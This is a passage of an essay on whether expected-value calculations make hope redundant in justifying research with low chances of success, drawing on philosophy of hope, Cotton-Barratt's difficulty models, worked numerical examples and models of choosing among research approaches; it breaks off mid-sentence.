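# Whether expected-value reasoning makes hope unnecessary for justifying low-probability research

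## What does it mean to say that expected value leaves nothing for hope to justify?

People often research problems they expect not to solve. A researcher who thinks her problem has a 2% chance of ever being solved might say she works on it because a solution would be so valuable that a small chance of one is enough, or because she hopes for one. Some people think the first reason makes the second redundant. In their view, if the value of a solution, multiplied by the chance that her work makes the difference, exceeds the value of the resources it uses, the work is worth doing whether or not she feels hopeful. Others think nobody can do that multiplication for a problem that may have no solution, so hope or plain commitment has to justify the work. The disagreement belongs partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and partly to the philosophy of hope.

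The first answer rests on expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a page on which the philanthropic funder explains its method, compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, so its expected value is

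0.10 × 5,000 + 0.90 × 0 = 500 deaths prevented.

The funder therefore ranks the two as equally promising, although the second will very probably fail. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it said it was open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. On its current page, it acknowledges more frankly that real decisions are rarely this simple, that it cannot calculate expected value precisely, and that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic.

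The researcher's own sum has a wrinkle that the grants do not. Her 2% is the chance that somebody solves the problem, and most of that chance might remain if she took another job. What belongs in the sum is the added probability of success: how much her work raises the chance of a solution, compared with not doing it. Say it raises the chance from 1.9% to 2%, and a solution would be worth $100 million. Her work then has an expected value of 0.001 × $100 million, or $100,000, and she has to set that against the opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same people, time and money. (All these figures are invented.)

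AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, is a current example of research with this structure. Researchers have so far faced what *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls the easy version of a central difficulty, and success there does not show how hard the rest will be. The tractability of alignment, meaning how far extra effort raises the chance of solving it, is therefore unknown.

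### What the researcher means by hope

Philosophers usually begin with what they call the standard account, which defines hope as desire for an outcome together with the belief that it is possible but not certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) quotes two classic versions. R. S. Downie (1963) held that the hoper must desire the thing and that it must be physically possible, which includes the improbable but excludes the certain and the merely logically possible. J. P. Day (1969) required only that the person wish for the thing and think it has some degree of probability, "however small". Day's version is more usable for research because it depends only on what the hoper thinks, while nobody can check in advance whether an unsolved problem meets Downie's condition.

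The two conditions sensibly exclude some cases. In an example from Milona's *Finding Hope*, a person can wish to ride a magical dragon across the galaxy, but someone who knows this is impossible does not hope for it. Nor does anyone hope that the sun will rise tomorrow. However, the conditions still seem to count too many cases as hope.

In *The nature of hope* (2009), Ariel Meirav objects that the standard account cannot distinguish hope from despair. Meirav imagines a man who comes home delighted with a lottery ticket and shows it to his wife. She wants the money as much as he does and agrees that the chance of winning is one in a hundred thousand, yet he is hopeful and she is not. The standard account has to treat them alike. The wife is amused rather than despairing, so the case shows at most that she lacks hope, but the account cannot explain even that difference. Meirav proposes adding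 the condition that the hoper sees some outside factor, such as fate or nature, as being on her side. Critics have found counterexamples to this condition. Someone can hope that a thoroughly corrupt political system will produce a decent result, and someone who has help from family and social programmes can still despair of finding a job.

The other objection is that the account misses hope's special force. In Adrienne Martin's much-discussed example, two patients with apparently terminal cancer, Alan and Bess, enter an early trial of a drug. They want a cure equally, and both know that the chance of one is below 1%. Alan keeps pointing out how poor the odds are and says that he enrolled to benefit others. Bess says that the slim chance keeps her going. Both hope, by Downie's standard and by Day's, but Bess's hope seems to do something that Alan's does not. Philip Pettit, Martin and Cheshire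 Calhoun have each proposed a missing ingredient, whether a resolve, a pattern of attention or a way of planning. Hope with such an ingredient is called substantial hope.

Milona argues that if Alan's desire matches Bess's in how far it moves him, how much of his attention it takes up, and how it feels, the sense that their hopes differ in kind fades. Milona does amend the standard account by requiring that the belief that the outcome is possible directly shape the desire. Alan may believe that recovery is possible and desire it, while the thought that he will not recover is what shapes his desire. This is a good reply to the objection about despair, but as a reply to the example of Alan and Bess it depends on redescribing the case. Readers who can easily imagine two people with equally intense desires and different hopes will feel little pressure to change their minds.

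On the standard account, the researcher hopes for a solution if she wants one and gives it a positive probability short of certainty. Her work can have a positive expected value only if a solution has a positive value and a positive probability. So if she accepts these inputs to her calculation, she already hopes, unless she is indifferent to something she judges valuable, as a bored employee might be. This kind of hope requires so little that it cannot justify much. It has no minimum probability, so a person who gives her project one chance in a billion has it, as does everyone holding a lottery ticket. If it were enough to justify research, it would justify nearly any project that anyone wanted to succeed. A serious dispute about whether research needs hope must therefore be about substantial hope.

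### The redundancy argument

The argument that expected value already justifies the research, so that hope adds no justification, can be set out in four lines.

1. If the expected net benefit of a piece of research beats that of the best alternative, that justifies doing it.
2. The expected net benefit of this piece of research does beat that of the best alternative.
3. Hope changes neither the probabilities nor the values.
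4. So hope adds no justification.

As written, the argument is not quite valid. Premises 1 and 2 justify the research without mentioning hope, which is enough to show that hope is unnecessary. They do not show that hope adds nothing, since a person can have two good reasons for doing one thing. That stronger conclusion, in line 4, follows only if premise 1 means that probabilities and values, combined by the expected-value rule, are the only things that bear on whether the research is worth doing. This is a much bolder claim, and it also implies that research that fails the expected-value test stays unjustified however much anyone hopes.

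Orthodox decision theory supports the bold reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes as standard, though contested, the view that an agent's beliefs and her desires or values completely determine what she chooses. Rioux (2021), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, uses an example to examine the corresponding view of rational choice. Gabriel and Jules are aspiring novelists whom the same six publishers have rejected. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely, but Gabriel hopes and keeps submitting, while Jules looks for other work. If beliefs and desires settle what is rational, the two men cannot both be right to choose as they do unless carrying on and giving up are equally good options. Rioux thinks that both can be right and that the theory should change to allow this.

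Replies to the argument differ in which premise they deny. It helps to have the machinery in view. For an action *A* with possible outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the general formula is

EV(*A*) = *p*₁*v*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*v*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*v*(*x*ₙ),

where each *p* is the probability of an outcome and each *v* its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which speaks of utility where this formula has value, splits the theory into three parts: a function that assigns numbers to outcomes, a function that assigns probabilities to events, and a rule that ranks actions by the resulting sum. It then lists four standing challenges to the theory, namely infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

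Someone who attacks premise 1 disputes the rule. They may accept every number in the sum and still deny that a minuscule chance of an enormous good should beat a sure and substantial one. Rioux's reply also disputes the rule. On that view, a hopeful person attends more to how good success would be than to how unlikely it is, and so gives the best outcome more weight in the decision than its probability alone would give it. This reply is compatible with premise 3. Gabriel's hope changes no probability or value, but the argument still fails because what he should do depends on something besides those two. The reply works only if reason permits the extra weight, which can't be merely a habit of Gabriel's. Rioux limits the claim, accepting that even a hopeful person will often do better to give up when the odds are very low.

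A more ordinary objection to premise 2 concerns its numbers. Perhaps a long run of failures should have lowered the probability, or the same people could do more good elsewhere. The most fundamental version of the objection is that the evidence does not support any single probability of success. This would mean that no one is entitled to assert premise 2, but it would not yet show that hope has a role in justifying the research. Defenders of hope would still have to explain why hope, rather than caution or a coin toss, should guide the decision when no probability is available.

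That leaves premise 3. The obvious objection is that hopeful people work harder and so succeed more often. If they do, hope raises the added probability of success, and the sum should include the increase. Luc Bovens has suggested, about hope in general, that hoping is also worth something in itself, partly because it is pleasant to imagine getting what one hopes for. That pleasure belongs in the sum too, as a benefit that is presumably small beside the stakes of the research. Strictly speaking, premise 3 is false in both cases, but this changes the expected-value view little, since hope has become one of the inputs and the sum still justifies the research.

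Calhoun, whom Rioux quotes, comes close to endorsing premise 3, although she is sympathetic to hope. She argues that hope could apparently play a part in deliberation itself only by distorting the probability that the person would otherwise have assigned. She concludes, as a defender of the redundancy argument could accept, that hope helps people stick to what they already have reason to do but gives them no further reason to do it.

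### Justifying, assuming and moving

People who say that research needs hope may have any of three roles in mind. Hope might justify the research by counting as a reason to do it. It might be an assumption that inquiry cannot do without, as the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held about the hope that a question has an answer. Or it might motivate researchers to keep working after many years. The redundancy argument is about the first role, so even if it succeeds, hope could still be indispensable in the other two.

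The third job is easy to mistake for the first because, in ordinary speech, "her reason for doing it" covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates them with the case of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The benefit to the company moves her, but it gives her, as Chancellor, no reason to introduce the tax, though the prospect of less child obesity might give her one. Bess's remark that the slim chance keeps her going likewise describes what moves her. It explains her conduct, but the same could be true of a patient in a worthless trial. An inventor of perpetual-motion machines who doesn't understand the physics may hope as hard as any cancer researcher, and the hope will move him just as well. Evidence that hope sustains effort is therefore evidence about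 what keeps people working, not about whether the work deserves the effort.

One could object that reasons come from desires, as some philosophers think. On this view, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because Ronnie wants to dance. The researcher's hope might likewise give her a reason, since hope includes a desire. But that reason would come from the desire alone, which Jules has without the hope, and substantial hope is supposed to be more than desire. If the expected-value sum measures the researcher's own preferences, it already includes her desire for a solution. If it measures something impersonal, such as deaths prevented, it excludes how badly she wants the solution, and a defender of desire-based reasons would have to explain why her wanting it should make the project a better use of public money.

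Hope is also different from optimism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an optimist desires an outcome and believes it more likely than not, or at least more likely than the evidence leads other people to believe. A researcher who gives her project a 2% chance of success would contradict her own estimate if she were an optimist in the first sense, but she can hope for success without contradicting it. A review for the John Templeton Foundation (2020), which funded a large project on both attitudes, accordingly recommends looking at their advantages and disadvantages separately. Because of this distinction, hope can't be dismissed as simply getting the odds wrong. It also can't be defended as a way to raise the estimate, since a researcher who talks her 2% up to 20% is still doing the same expected-value calculation, only with a less accurate probability.

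Belief in success is an even stronger attitude, and some philosophers think that seriously deciding to do something requires believing that one will do it. Rioux, in *Hope*, gives the counterexample of Betsy, who has a poor record with exercise and has decided to run a marathon. She tries different training plans, finds a running partner and hires an expensive coach. She is not confident that she will succeed, but she does not believe that she will fail either, and she says that she hopes to run. It would be odd to call her insincere. Morton and Paul, in *Grit*, put more weight on confidence. They observe that people often quit because they stop believing that further effort will succeed, and argue that it can be rational for this belief to be somewhat resilient after setbacks. Their argument may sometimes fit Betsy, but it is less help to the researcher, who was never confident to begin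 with. Betsy's main obstacle is her own will, and nobody doubts that people can run marathons, whereas the researcher may do everything right for thirty years on a problem that has no solution.

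## How is the expected value of work on a problem of unknown difficulty worked out?

Premise 2 of the redundancy argument holds that a piece of research beats its best alternative. For a problem that may have no solution, checking this takes numbers that nobody can look up, although the test itself is easy to state. Let Δ*p* be the added probability of success, *V* the value of a solution, *H* the expected harm from the work and *C* its cost. The research passes if its expected net benefit,

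Δ*p* × *V* − *H* − *C*,

is positive and larger than that of the best alternative.

People often shorten this to stakes times probability, replacing Δ*p* with the chance that somebody will find a solution. The two can differ greatly. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the example of a campaigner who puts even odds on a city council passing a bill. The councillors may be undecided, or the mayor may have taken a firm position that most of them will follow, and the campaigner doesn't know which way it goes. The odds are even in both cases, but lobbying will achieve much more if the councillors are undecided.

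In Forethought's model, a given effort shifts the log-odds of an outcome (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) by the same amount whatever the starting probability. The probability then rises roughly in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at one half and almost nothing near 0 or 1. Suppose a city council bill is 95% likely to pass if the mayor supports it and 5% likely if the mayor opposes it. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0475 either way, compared with 0.25 for an undecided council with a 50% chance of passing the bill, so the same lobbying moves the probability about a fifth as far. Likewise, if a research problem is either insoluble or about to be solved by the people already working on it, one more researcher will hardly matter, even when the overall chance of a solution is 50%.

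A related mistake is to average the stakes and the chances separately and then multiply them. In an example from *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024), a coin toss decides which of two puzzles goes into a box. One pays $1,000, but the solver has less than one chance in a thousand of finishing it within the hour. The other pays $1, and almost anyone can do it. An hour's attempt is worth less than $1, because the prize is large only when the puzzle is nearly impossible. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of about one half gives $250 instead. Important research problems may well have the same pattern, since people have usually solved the important ones that were easy.

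The shortcut also leaves out opportunity cost and harm. Even a very promising project is a bad idea if it is as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one.

### Cotton-Barratt's box

The hardest term to estimate is usually Δ*p*. We can estimate fairly well what it would take to give every child a laptop, but not what it would take to build an economical fusion reactor, even to the nearest factor of ten. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed some deliberately crude models for problems like fusion.

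The calculation starts by assuming that each problem has a difficulty *D*, the amount of resources needed to solve it, and that putting in less yields nothing. This is a simplification, since resources vary in quality and luck plays a part, but Cotton-Barratt does not expect this to change the estimates much. Because nobody knows *D*, the chance of having a solution rises smoothly as more resources go in, even though the solution would arrive all at once.

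Cotton-Barratt then defines what it means not to know the order of magnitude of *D*. Roughly, there is no figure *X* for which one would give *D* more than a 30% chance of lying between *X* and 10*X*. (The 30% is adjustable.) On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold step has the same width, the beliefs of someone this ignorant form a broad and fairly smooth curve. Cotton-Barratt replaces the curve with a flat box. It runs from *x*, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to *y*, the most that could plausibly be necessary. This is a log-uniform prior, meaning a starting distribution that gives every doubling of difficulty inside the box the same probability. The chance of a solution by the time people have spent *z* is the fraction of the box that lies to the left of *z*:

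P(solution by *z*) = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

If *x* is 10 researcher-years and *y* is 10,000, the box contains three tenfold bands. The first 100 researcher-years cover one of them, so the chance of success by then is one third.

Going from *z* to 2*z* adds log 2 / log(*y*/*x*) to the chance of success, whatever the value of *z*. The step from 10 researcher-years to 20 therefore adds as much as the step from 5,000 to 10,000, which takes 500 times as much work. A single extra unit adds 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*x*)), so it helps less the more work has already been done, which favours neglected problems.

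A wider box also means a smaller Δ*p*, because the same doubling covers a smaller share of it. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses this to criticise the common argument that the world is not quite on track to solve some problem, that one more push would be enough, and that nearly all the value of a solution therefore depends on the push. That would follow only if people knew *D* fairly exactly. The essay instead recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that one's own work very probably won't make the difference but the small chance it will can still fully justify the effort. This attitude is close to the redundancy argument, and a person could hold it without substantial hope. A single best guess can also mislead in the other direction. If it puts *D* far out of reach, further work looks worthless, whereas the box leaves some chance that the problem is easier than it seems.

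Suppose people have spent *z* without finding a solution, and would have recognised one. *D* must then be larger than *z*. If they have learned nothing else, they should cut off the part of the box to the left of *z* and rescale the rest, which makes the chance of success from the next unit 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*z*)). People often also learn from a failure which approach does not work, and that calls for a more detailed update.

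Cotton-Barratt also considers a model with no upper bound. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem's difficulty might want a prior that has the same form in any units, and only a power law does. After *z* units without success, it becomes a Pareto distribution, where the chance that the difficulty *D* exceeds a larger figure *d* is (*z*/*d*)^α. The next unit then succeeds with probability α/*z*. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) had used this distribution in *Predicting AGI* to model the time until AI researchers would have a clear path to general AI. The model is hard to use because hardly anyone has intuitions about the shape parameter α, whereas people can at least argue about an upper bound.

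The two models can give almost the same answer for amounts of work close to what has already been done. If the box runs from 10 to 10,000, 100 units of work have been done, and α is set so that both models give the next unit the same chance of success, then the next doubling of work has a 15% chance of success in the box and 14% under the Pareto distribution. Their predictions diverge in the distant future. The Pareto distribution implies that enough work will certainly solve the problem, which is a strange conclusion to draw from ignorance of its difficulty.

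Some evidence supports equal returns to each doubling, but it comes from whole fields. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher's 1978 finding that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern. A field contains many problems, and people tend to solve the easier ones first, which could produce this pattern whatever anyone believed beforehand. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the drug figures may have other causes too. The evidence therefore makes the box a reasonable default for a single problem, but doesn't show that anyone's particular box is right.

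### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that *D* lies between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years if the problem is soluble. Before anyone began, there was a 50% chance that it was insoluble. Researchers have spent 100 researcher-years on it without finding a solution, and a funder is considering another 100. The funder would give up 5,000 researcher-years of work of ordinary value to have a solution.

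First the funder has to take account of the failure so far. The first 100 researcher-years had a one in three chance of success if the problem was soluble and none if it was not. So the chance of reaching this point without a solution was

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 5/6.

The part of this in which the problem is soluble is 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that it is soluble has therefore fallen from 50% to

(1/3) / (5/6) = 40%.

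If it is soluble, *D* now lies somewhere between 100 and 10,000, and the next 100 researcher-years double the total from 100 to 200. Their chance of success is

log(200/100) / log(10,000/100) ≈ 15%.

Multiplying the two gives Δ*p* ≈ 0.40 × 0.15 ≈ 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.06 × 5,000 = 300 researcher-years, which is three times the effort the work requires.

Failure has raised the chance of success from the next doubling, which was only about 5% at the outset. The first 100 researcher-years ruled out the easier levels of difficulty, so the remaining probability is spread over fewer doublings. But the next doubling takes 100 researcher-years, while going from 10 to 20 took only 10, so each researcher-year now adds much less to the chance of success.

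Suppose the same 100 researcher-years could produce 400 researcher-years' worth of value on another project. After subtracting the cost, the hard problem offers 200 and the alternative offers 300. The funder should choose the alternative, even though the research on the hard problem is worth more than it costs. That research might not be worth its cost if it could also cause harm. A 2% chance of damage as bad as the solution is good would reduce its net value from 200 to 100, and a 4% chance would reduce it to zero.

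The argument against the hard problem is that a better alternative exists, not that the next 100 researcher-years have a 94% chance of producing nothing. On these figures, anyone who appealed to hope to defend the hard problem over the alternative would be asking the funder to accept an expected loss of 100 researcher-years.

### When the work only brings a solution forward

The example assumes that if the funder does not pay for the next 100 researcher-years, nobody ever will, which is often false. In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt points out that research left undone now usually gets done later, so the main effect of doing it now is to get the benefits of a solution sooner. Problems with a deadline are an exception, because the value of the work depends on how much it raises the probability of success by that date. For example, someone who needs to read one encrypted message gains nothing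 from a method that arrives too late.

In the simplest case, a single funder can do some research today or keep the money for a year and do the same research then. If *z* is total spending on the problem so far and *k* measures tractability, each unit spent today has a chance of about *k*/*z* of producing a solution a year earlier. If having the solution for that extra year is worth *B*, the expected gain per unit is *kB*/*z*. Waiting earns interest at a rate *i*. The two are equal when *z* = *kB*/*i*, so the funder should keep funding research until total spending reaches that level. Cotton-Barratt uses an interest rate of 3% and a *k* of 1/15, which roughly fits a belief that there is an even chance of success before total research reaches a thousand times its present level. Total spending should then be about twice the yearly benefit.

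This treatment shrinks both sides of the worked example. Suppose the solution yields 100 researcher-years of benefit in each of the next 50 years, for the same total of 5,000, and the funder can do the work now or in five years. Starting now adds a 6% chance of five extra years of benefit, worth 0.06 × 500 = 30 researcher-years. Waiting earns interest on the money that would fund 100 researcher-years, worth about 16. The funder should still start now, but the advantage falls from 200 researcher-years to 14.

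With other funders in the field, an extra dollar moves a solution forward by a sliver of a year, and the sliver is smaller the more everyone else is spending. It also frees money that others would have spent on the problem in its final stretch, although Cotton-Barratt thinks this rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of two. If the other funders don't react to the extra dollar and their budgets grow steadily, the return on it is roughly

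*B* × *p* / (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*)),

where *R* is annual spending on the problem and *p* is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches *y*. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt put in $5 billion of annual spending, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time spending had grown a hundredfold. The result was $22 of benefit for each dollar. Cotton-Barratt took this as a reason for a more careful calculation, which seems right. Much of the result comes from the trillion dollars a year, and that is a guess about economics that has nothing to do with how hard fusion is.

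### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

Philosophers of science arrived at similar calculations by asking why scientists work on theories they have little reason to believe. In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, or treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, or working on it. Scientists need evidence to accept a theory, but they can reasonably pursue one while the evidence still favours a rival. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, most research pointed to acid as the cause, so it was too early to accept their idea but well worth testing it.

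Paul Feyerabend argued that nobody can judge how a theory will perform until people have worked on it, so it is a mistake to demand a guarantee beforehand. This seems to leave hope as the only basis for pursuing a new theory and superstition as the only basis for not pursuing it. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, an introduction to the subject, replies that this dilemma is only apparent, because scientists can have evidence of promise before they have evidence of truth. Examples include a good analogy with a well-understood system and a new instrument that makes a theory testable. This seems enough to answer the claim that early decisions rest only on hope, but it does not establish that signs of promise are strong enough to produce a number like 6%.

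Laudan measured a theory's promise by its recent rate of solving problems. This measure doesn't work for a theory too new to have a record, and it can misjudge older ones. General relativity made little progress between about 1925 and 1955, when few physicists worked on it, and then revived strongly. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, use this history to argue for comparing expected benefits with costs, since a field's slow progress may only reflect neglect. The same advice follows from Cotton-Barratt's box, which depends on how much work people have done, not on how long the problem has been open.

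Charles Sanders Peirce had already proposed an economy of research in a note of 1879. *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes the note as a model for choosing among research projects and arguably the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Peirce was thinking mainly of measurement, where more money buys more precision. In a later note, online since 2004 as *§23. Economy of Research*, he observes that as knowledge becomes fuller and more precise, its value rises more and more slowly while its cost rises faster and faster. One should therefore begin with the study that adds the most value for its cost and continue until a second study would add as much, then work on both, keeping their returns equal, until a third would add as much, and so on.

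An all-or-nothing problem does not look suited to this rule, because work on it yields nothing until the solution arrives. But ignorance of *D* turns the single jump into a gradual curve of expected returns, and the rule then applies. In the worked example it gives a slightly different answer from the comparison of whole blocks. The next researcher-year on the hard problem has an expected return of about 4.3 researcher-years. If the alternative returns a steady 4, the funder should spend about nine more researcher-years on the hard problem, by which point its return will have fallen to 4, and then switch. This is only sensible if nine researcher-years are enough to try something. (Nobody expects the next $100 to produce a fusion reactor, as Cotton-Barratt admits, although the formula gives it a chance.)

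Duerr and Fischer develop Peirce's idea into a general framework. An idea is pursuit-worthy in the absolute sense if its expected gain in knowledge is large enough to justify the cost, and in the comparative sense if its balance of gains and costs is better than a rival's. The hard problem in the worked example passes the absolute test and fails the comparative one. Duerr and Fischer do not expect anyone to calculate such gains. They think competent judges should weigh an idea's prospects of having qualities such as explanatory power and simplicity, and that reasonable judges may disagree. Fischer writes the rule as a formula, pursuit-worthiness = expected epistemic gain − cost, but doubts that the two sides have a common unit, or that anyone can list every outcome of foundational research with its probability. Both works deal mainly with gains in knowledge, so a cure's value to patients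 would have to be added separately.

Duerr and Fischer's most useful addition to the expected-value test is that failed research can have value. It can have what they call extrinsic benefits, which are by-products, such as a better measuring technique, that people keep whether or not the main idea succeeds. The extreme case is a "no-lose" project, in which researchers would learn something important from every foreseeable outcome. Before physicists found the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012, they had strong theoretical reasons to think they would find either the Higgs or some other new phenomenon at the energies the collider could reach. They could be confident of learning something even if they doubted that the Higgs existed.

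By-products belong in the sum as a separate term. Suppose that in the 94% of cases where the next 100 researcher-years bring no solution, they still leave behind methods or data worth 110. That adds about 103 to the 300, bringing the hard problem's expected value to about 403, just above the alternative's 400. But failed projects rarely produce by-products worth more than the work put into them. The alternative will also have by-products, and anyone who counts them for the hard problem should count them for the alternative too.

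*Scientific Promise* extends the framework from theories to experiments and distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty about their results. Scientists may not know which of the possible outcomes will occur, and the formula's probabilities account for this. They may also fail to foresee an outcome, which leaves a term out of the sum. This happened with X-rays and with the cosmic background radiation, which Penzias and Wilson at first took for unwanted noise in their antenna. Fischer suggests making lucky surprises more likely by using instruments that can detect many kinds of thing. But unforeseen outcomes can also be harmful, so they are no general argument for going ahead. Scientists can also misjudge what a result will be worth, which in the worked example means doubt about the 5,000. The Higgs discovery was a triumph, yet it disappointed many physicists because it gave no hint of anything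 beyond the existing theory.

It may be wrong to simply subtract some harms from a project's expected benefits. Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa, whose proposal Fischer discusses, criticise research using obligations and prohibitions, such as a prohibition on making laboratory animals suffer needlessly. They allow stronger considerations to override a prohibition. Duerr and Fischer object that most projects have both attractions and drawbacks, and that a list of rules gives little help in comparing them. This objection has force when the drawback is expense, but less when it is an injury to people who never agreed to the risk, because many would think that even a large benefit to someone else does not by itself justify the injury.

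### Where the models are weak

The worked example depends on a handful of guesses. Changing them one at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the example | Added probability of success | Expected benefit (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 301 |
| Lower bound of 1, not 10 | 5.0% | 251 |
| Upper bound of 1,000,000, not 10,000 | 3.3% | 167 |
| Half of all solutions would go unrecognised | 2.7% | 137 |
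| Prior chance of insolubility 90%, not 50% | 1.0% | 52 |
| Prior chance of insolubility 99%, not 50% | 0.1% | 5 |

The expected benefit is not very sensitive to the bounds. Raising the upper bound a hundredfold cuts the benefit by less than half, because the benefit depends on the bound's logarithm. Thomas Kwa generalizes this in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022). If a typical problem has a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources, a problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that.

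This reassurance holds only for people who are ignorant of how hard the problem is. A comment on Kwa's essay calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior" and gives the COVID vaccine as a counterexample. At the start of the pandemic, going from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people, since distribution alone would cost far more, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion plainly did. Cotton-Barratt also describes a case in which people already have a slow method that would certainly work for 100,000 units of effort. They are uncertain only about whether a shortcut exists, so a large part of the probability sits at the top end of the range. A flat distribution is unsuitable for people who have this kind of information.

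The probability that the problem is insoluble affects the result far more than the upper bound does. Raising that probability from 50% to 99% divides the benefit by 60. Raising the upper bound alone would have the same effect only if it reached about 10^151 researcher-years. In the example, the work stops covering its cost once the prior probability of insolubility passes about 81%, and many people would struggle to say whether they would put it at 70% or 90% for an obscure problem. Kwa's exceptions are problems with this risk: those that may have no solution even in theory, and those that nobody has any idea how to attack. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, however great the rewards, because it had no way to attack them.

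In a note available online as *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce describes a surveyor who measures one part of a route at great expense and with extraordinary precision, but takes the other part from a driver's guess. Refining the bounds on *D* while guessing the chance that the problem is insoluble is much like this. A funder would do better to put the first few researcher-years into finding out whether a solution is possible, since even a proof that it isn't would free everyone else for other work. If no evidence supports a particular probability of insolubility, the calculation has to use a range of probabilities or be abandoned.

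The models also assume that people would recognise a solution when they had one. In the table, unrecognised solutions cut the benefit by more than half. They also make past failures less informative, because someone may already have found the answer without anyone realising it. Similarly, Fischer's probability of an experimental result depends on both whether the thing exists and whether the experiment could detect it. The importance of this varies by subject. A mathematician can check a proof, and a fusion reactor either produces power or does not. It is harder to know whether a theory of ethics is correct, or whether a safety method will hold up in conditions that nobody has yet been able to test. False positives are worse still, and the box omits them. If people act on a solution that does not work, the error belongs under *H* and could be larger than everything else in the sum.

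## What should failure so far do to the case for carrying on?

The worked example treated 100 failed researcher-years as a single piece of evidence about how hard the problem is. Failure is harder to interpret for the person doing the work. If she has spent a year on one approach without success, the approach may be wrong, in which case she should try another, or it may be right but need more time, in which case she should keep at it. If someone who went by the odds would quit at this point, she may need hope to carry on, so we need to work out what that person would do.

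### A bad approach or a hard problem?

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who pays a fixed cost each time she comes up with a new approach. Each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the others, and the problem is either easy or hard. Only work on a valid approach can succeed, and success comes at a random time, which tends to be sooner if the problem is easy. She wants a solution as soon as possible and can divide her effort among all the approaches she has so far. She observes only whether she has found a solution.

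Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being valid and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 1 a year if the problem is easy and 0.1 a year if it is hard. Its chance of producing nothing in the first year is therefore 37% on an easy problem and 90% on a hard one. To update after a failed year, we multiply the probability of each combination of validity and difficulty by its chance of a year without success, then rescale the results to total 100%.

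| Approach and problem | At the start | After one failed year |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, easy | 25% | 11.2% |
| Valid, hard | 25% | 27.6% |
| Flawed, easy | 25% | 30.6% |
| Flawed, hard | 25% | 30.6% |

The approach she tried is now 39% likely to be valid, and the problem is 58% likely to be hard. The expected success rate was 0.275 a year at the start. It is now 0.112 × 1 + 0.276 × 0.1, or about 0.14, for the approach she tried, and 0.5 × (0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.1), or about 0.24, for a new one. So the failure lowers the expected success rate of every approach, including those she has not thought of yet, but much more for the one she tried.

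If a researcher knew how hard the problem was, her best plan would be to work on each approach for the same length of time, then drop it for good and start another. That length of time would be longer when starting a new approach takes more resources, and shorter when valid approaches work quickly.

Not knowing how hard the problem is can make it sensible to return to an approach that has failed so far. Say that she pays for a second approach, which also fails for a year. The problem is now 66% likely to be hard. The first failure is therefore weaker evidence against the first approach, because even a valid approach to a hard problem would probably have produced nothing yet, and the chance that the first approach is valid rises from 38.9% to 40.5%. Its expected success rate still falls, from 0.14 to 0.12, because any success would now probably be slow. But the rate for a new approach falls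 further, from 0.24 to 0.20. A new approach is still the better bet if it is free, but if it is expensive enough, she should return to the two she already has before paying for a third.

Wu proves that the best plan has this form throughout. The researcher works on her newest approach until it has had as much effort as the others, then splits her effort equally among all of them. She comes up with another only when each has reached a threshold, which rises with every new approach. In one of Wu's examples, which uses different figures, the researcher spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach and 1.06 on the second, then goes back to both for 0.13 before coming up with a third.

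The researcher in the model persists because the probabilities and costs favour it, though to a colleague she might seem unable to let go of a failed idea. She has no loyalty to her ideas and no hope beyond the desire and belief that make up hope on the standard account. Real scientists who revive old ideas may not be reasoning this way. Wu points out that if some approaches look better than others from the outset, it can make sense to go back to old ones even when the difficulty is known.

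### When to stop

Choosing between approaches is a different matter from choosing whether to work on the problem at all. Wu's main analysis largely sets the second choice aside by assuming that the problem is worth undertaking. If a solution is worth 1, a new approach costs *c*, and the researcher discounts the future at a rate *r*, the assumption is that

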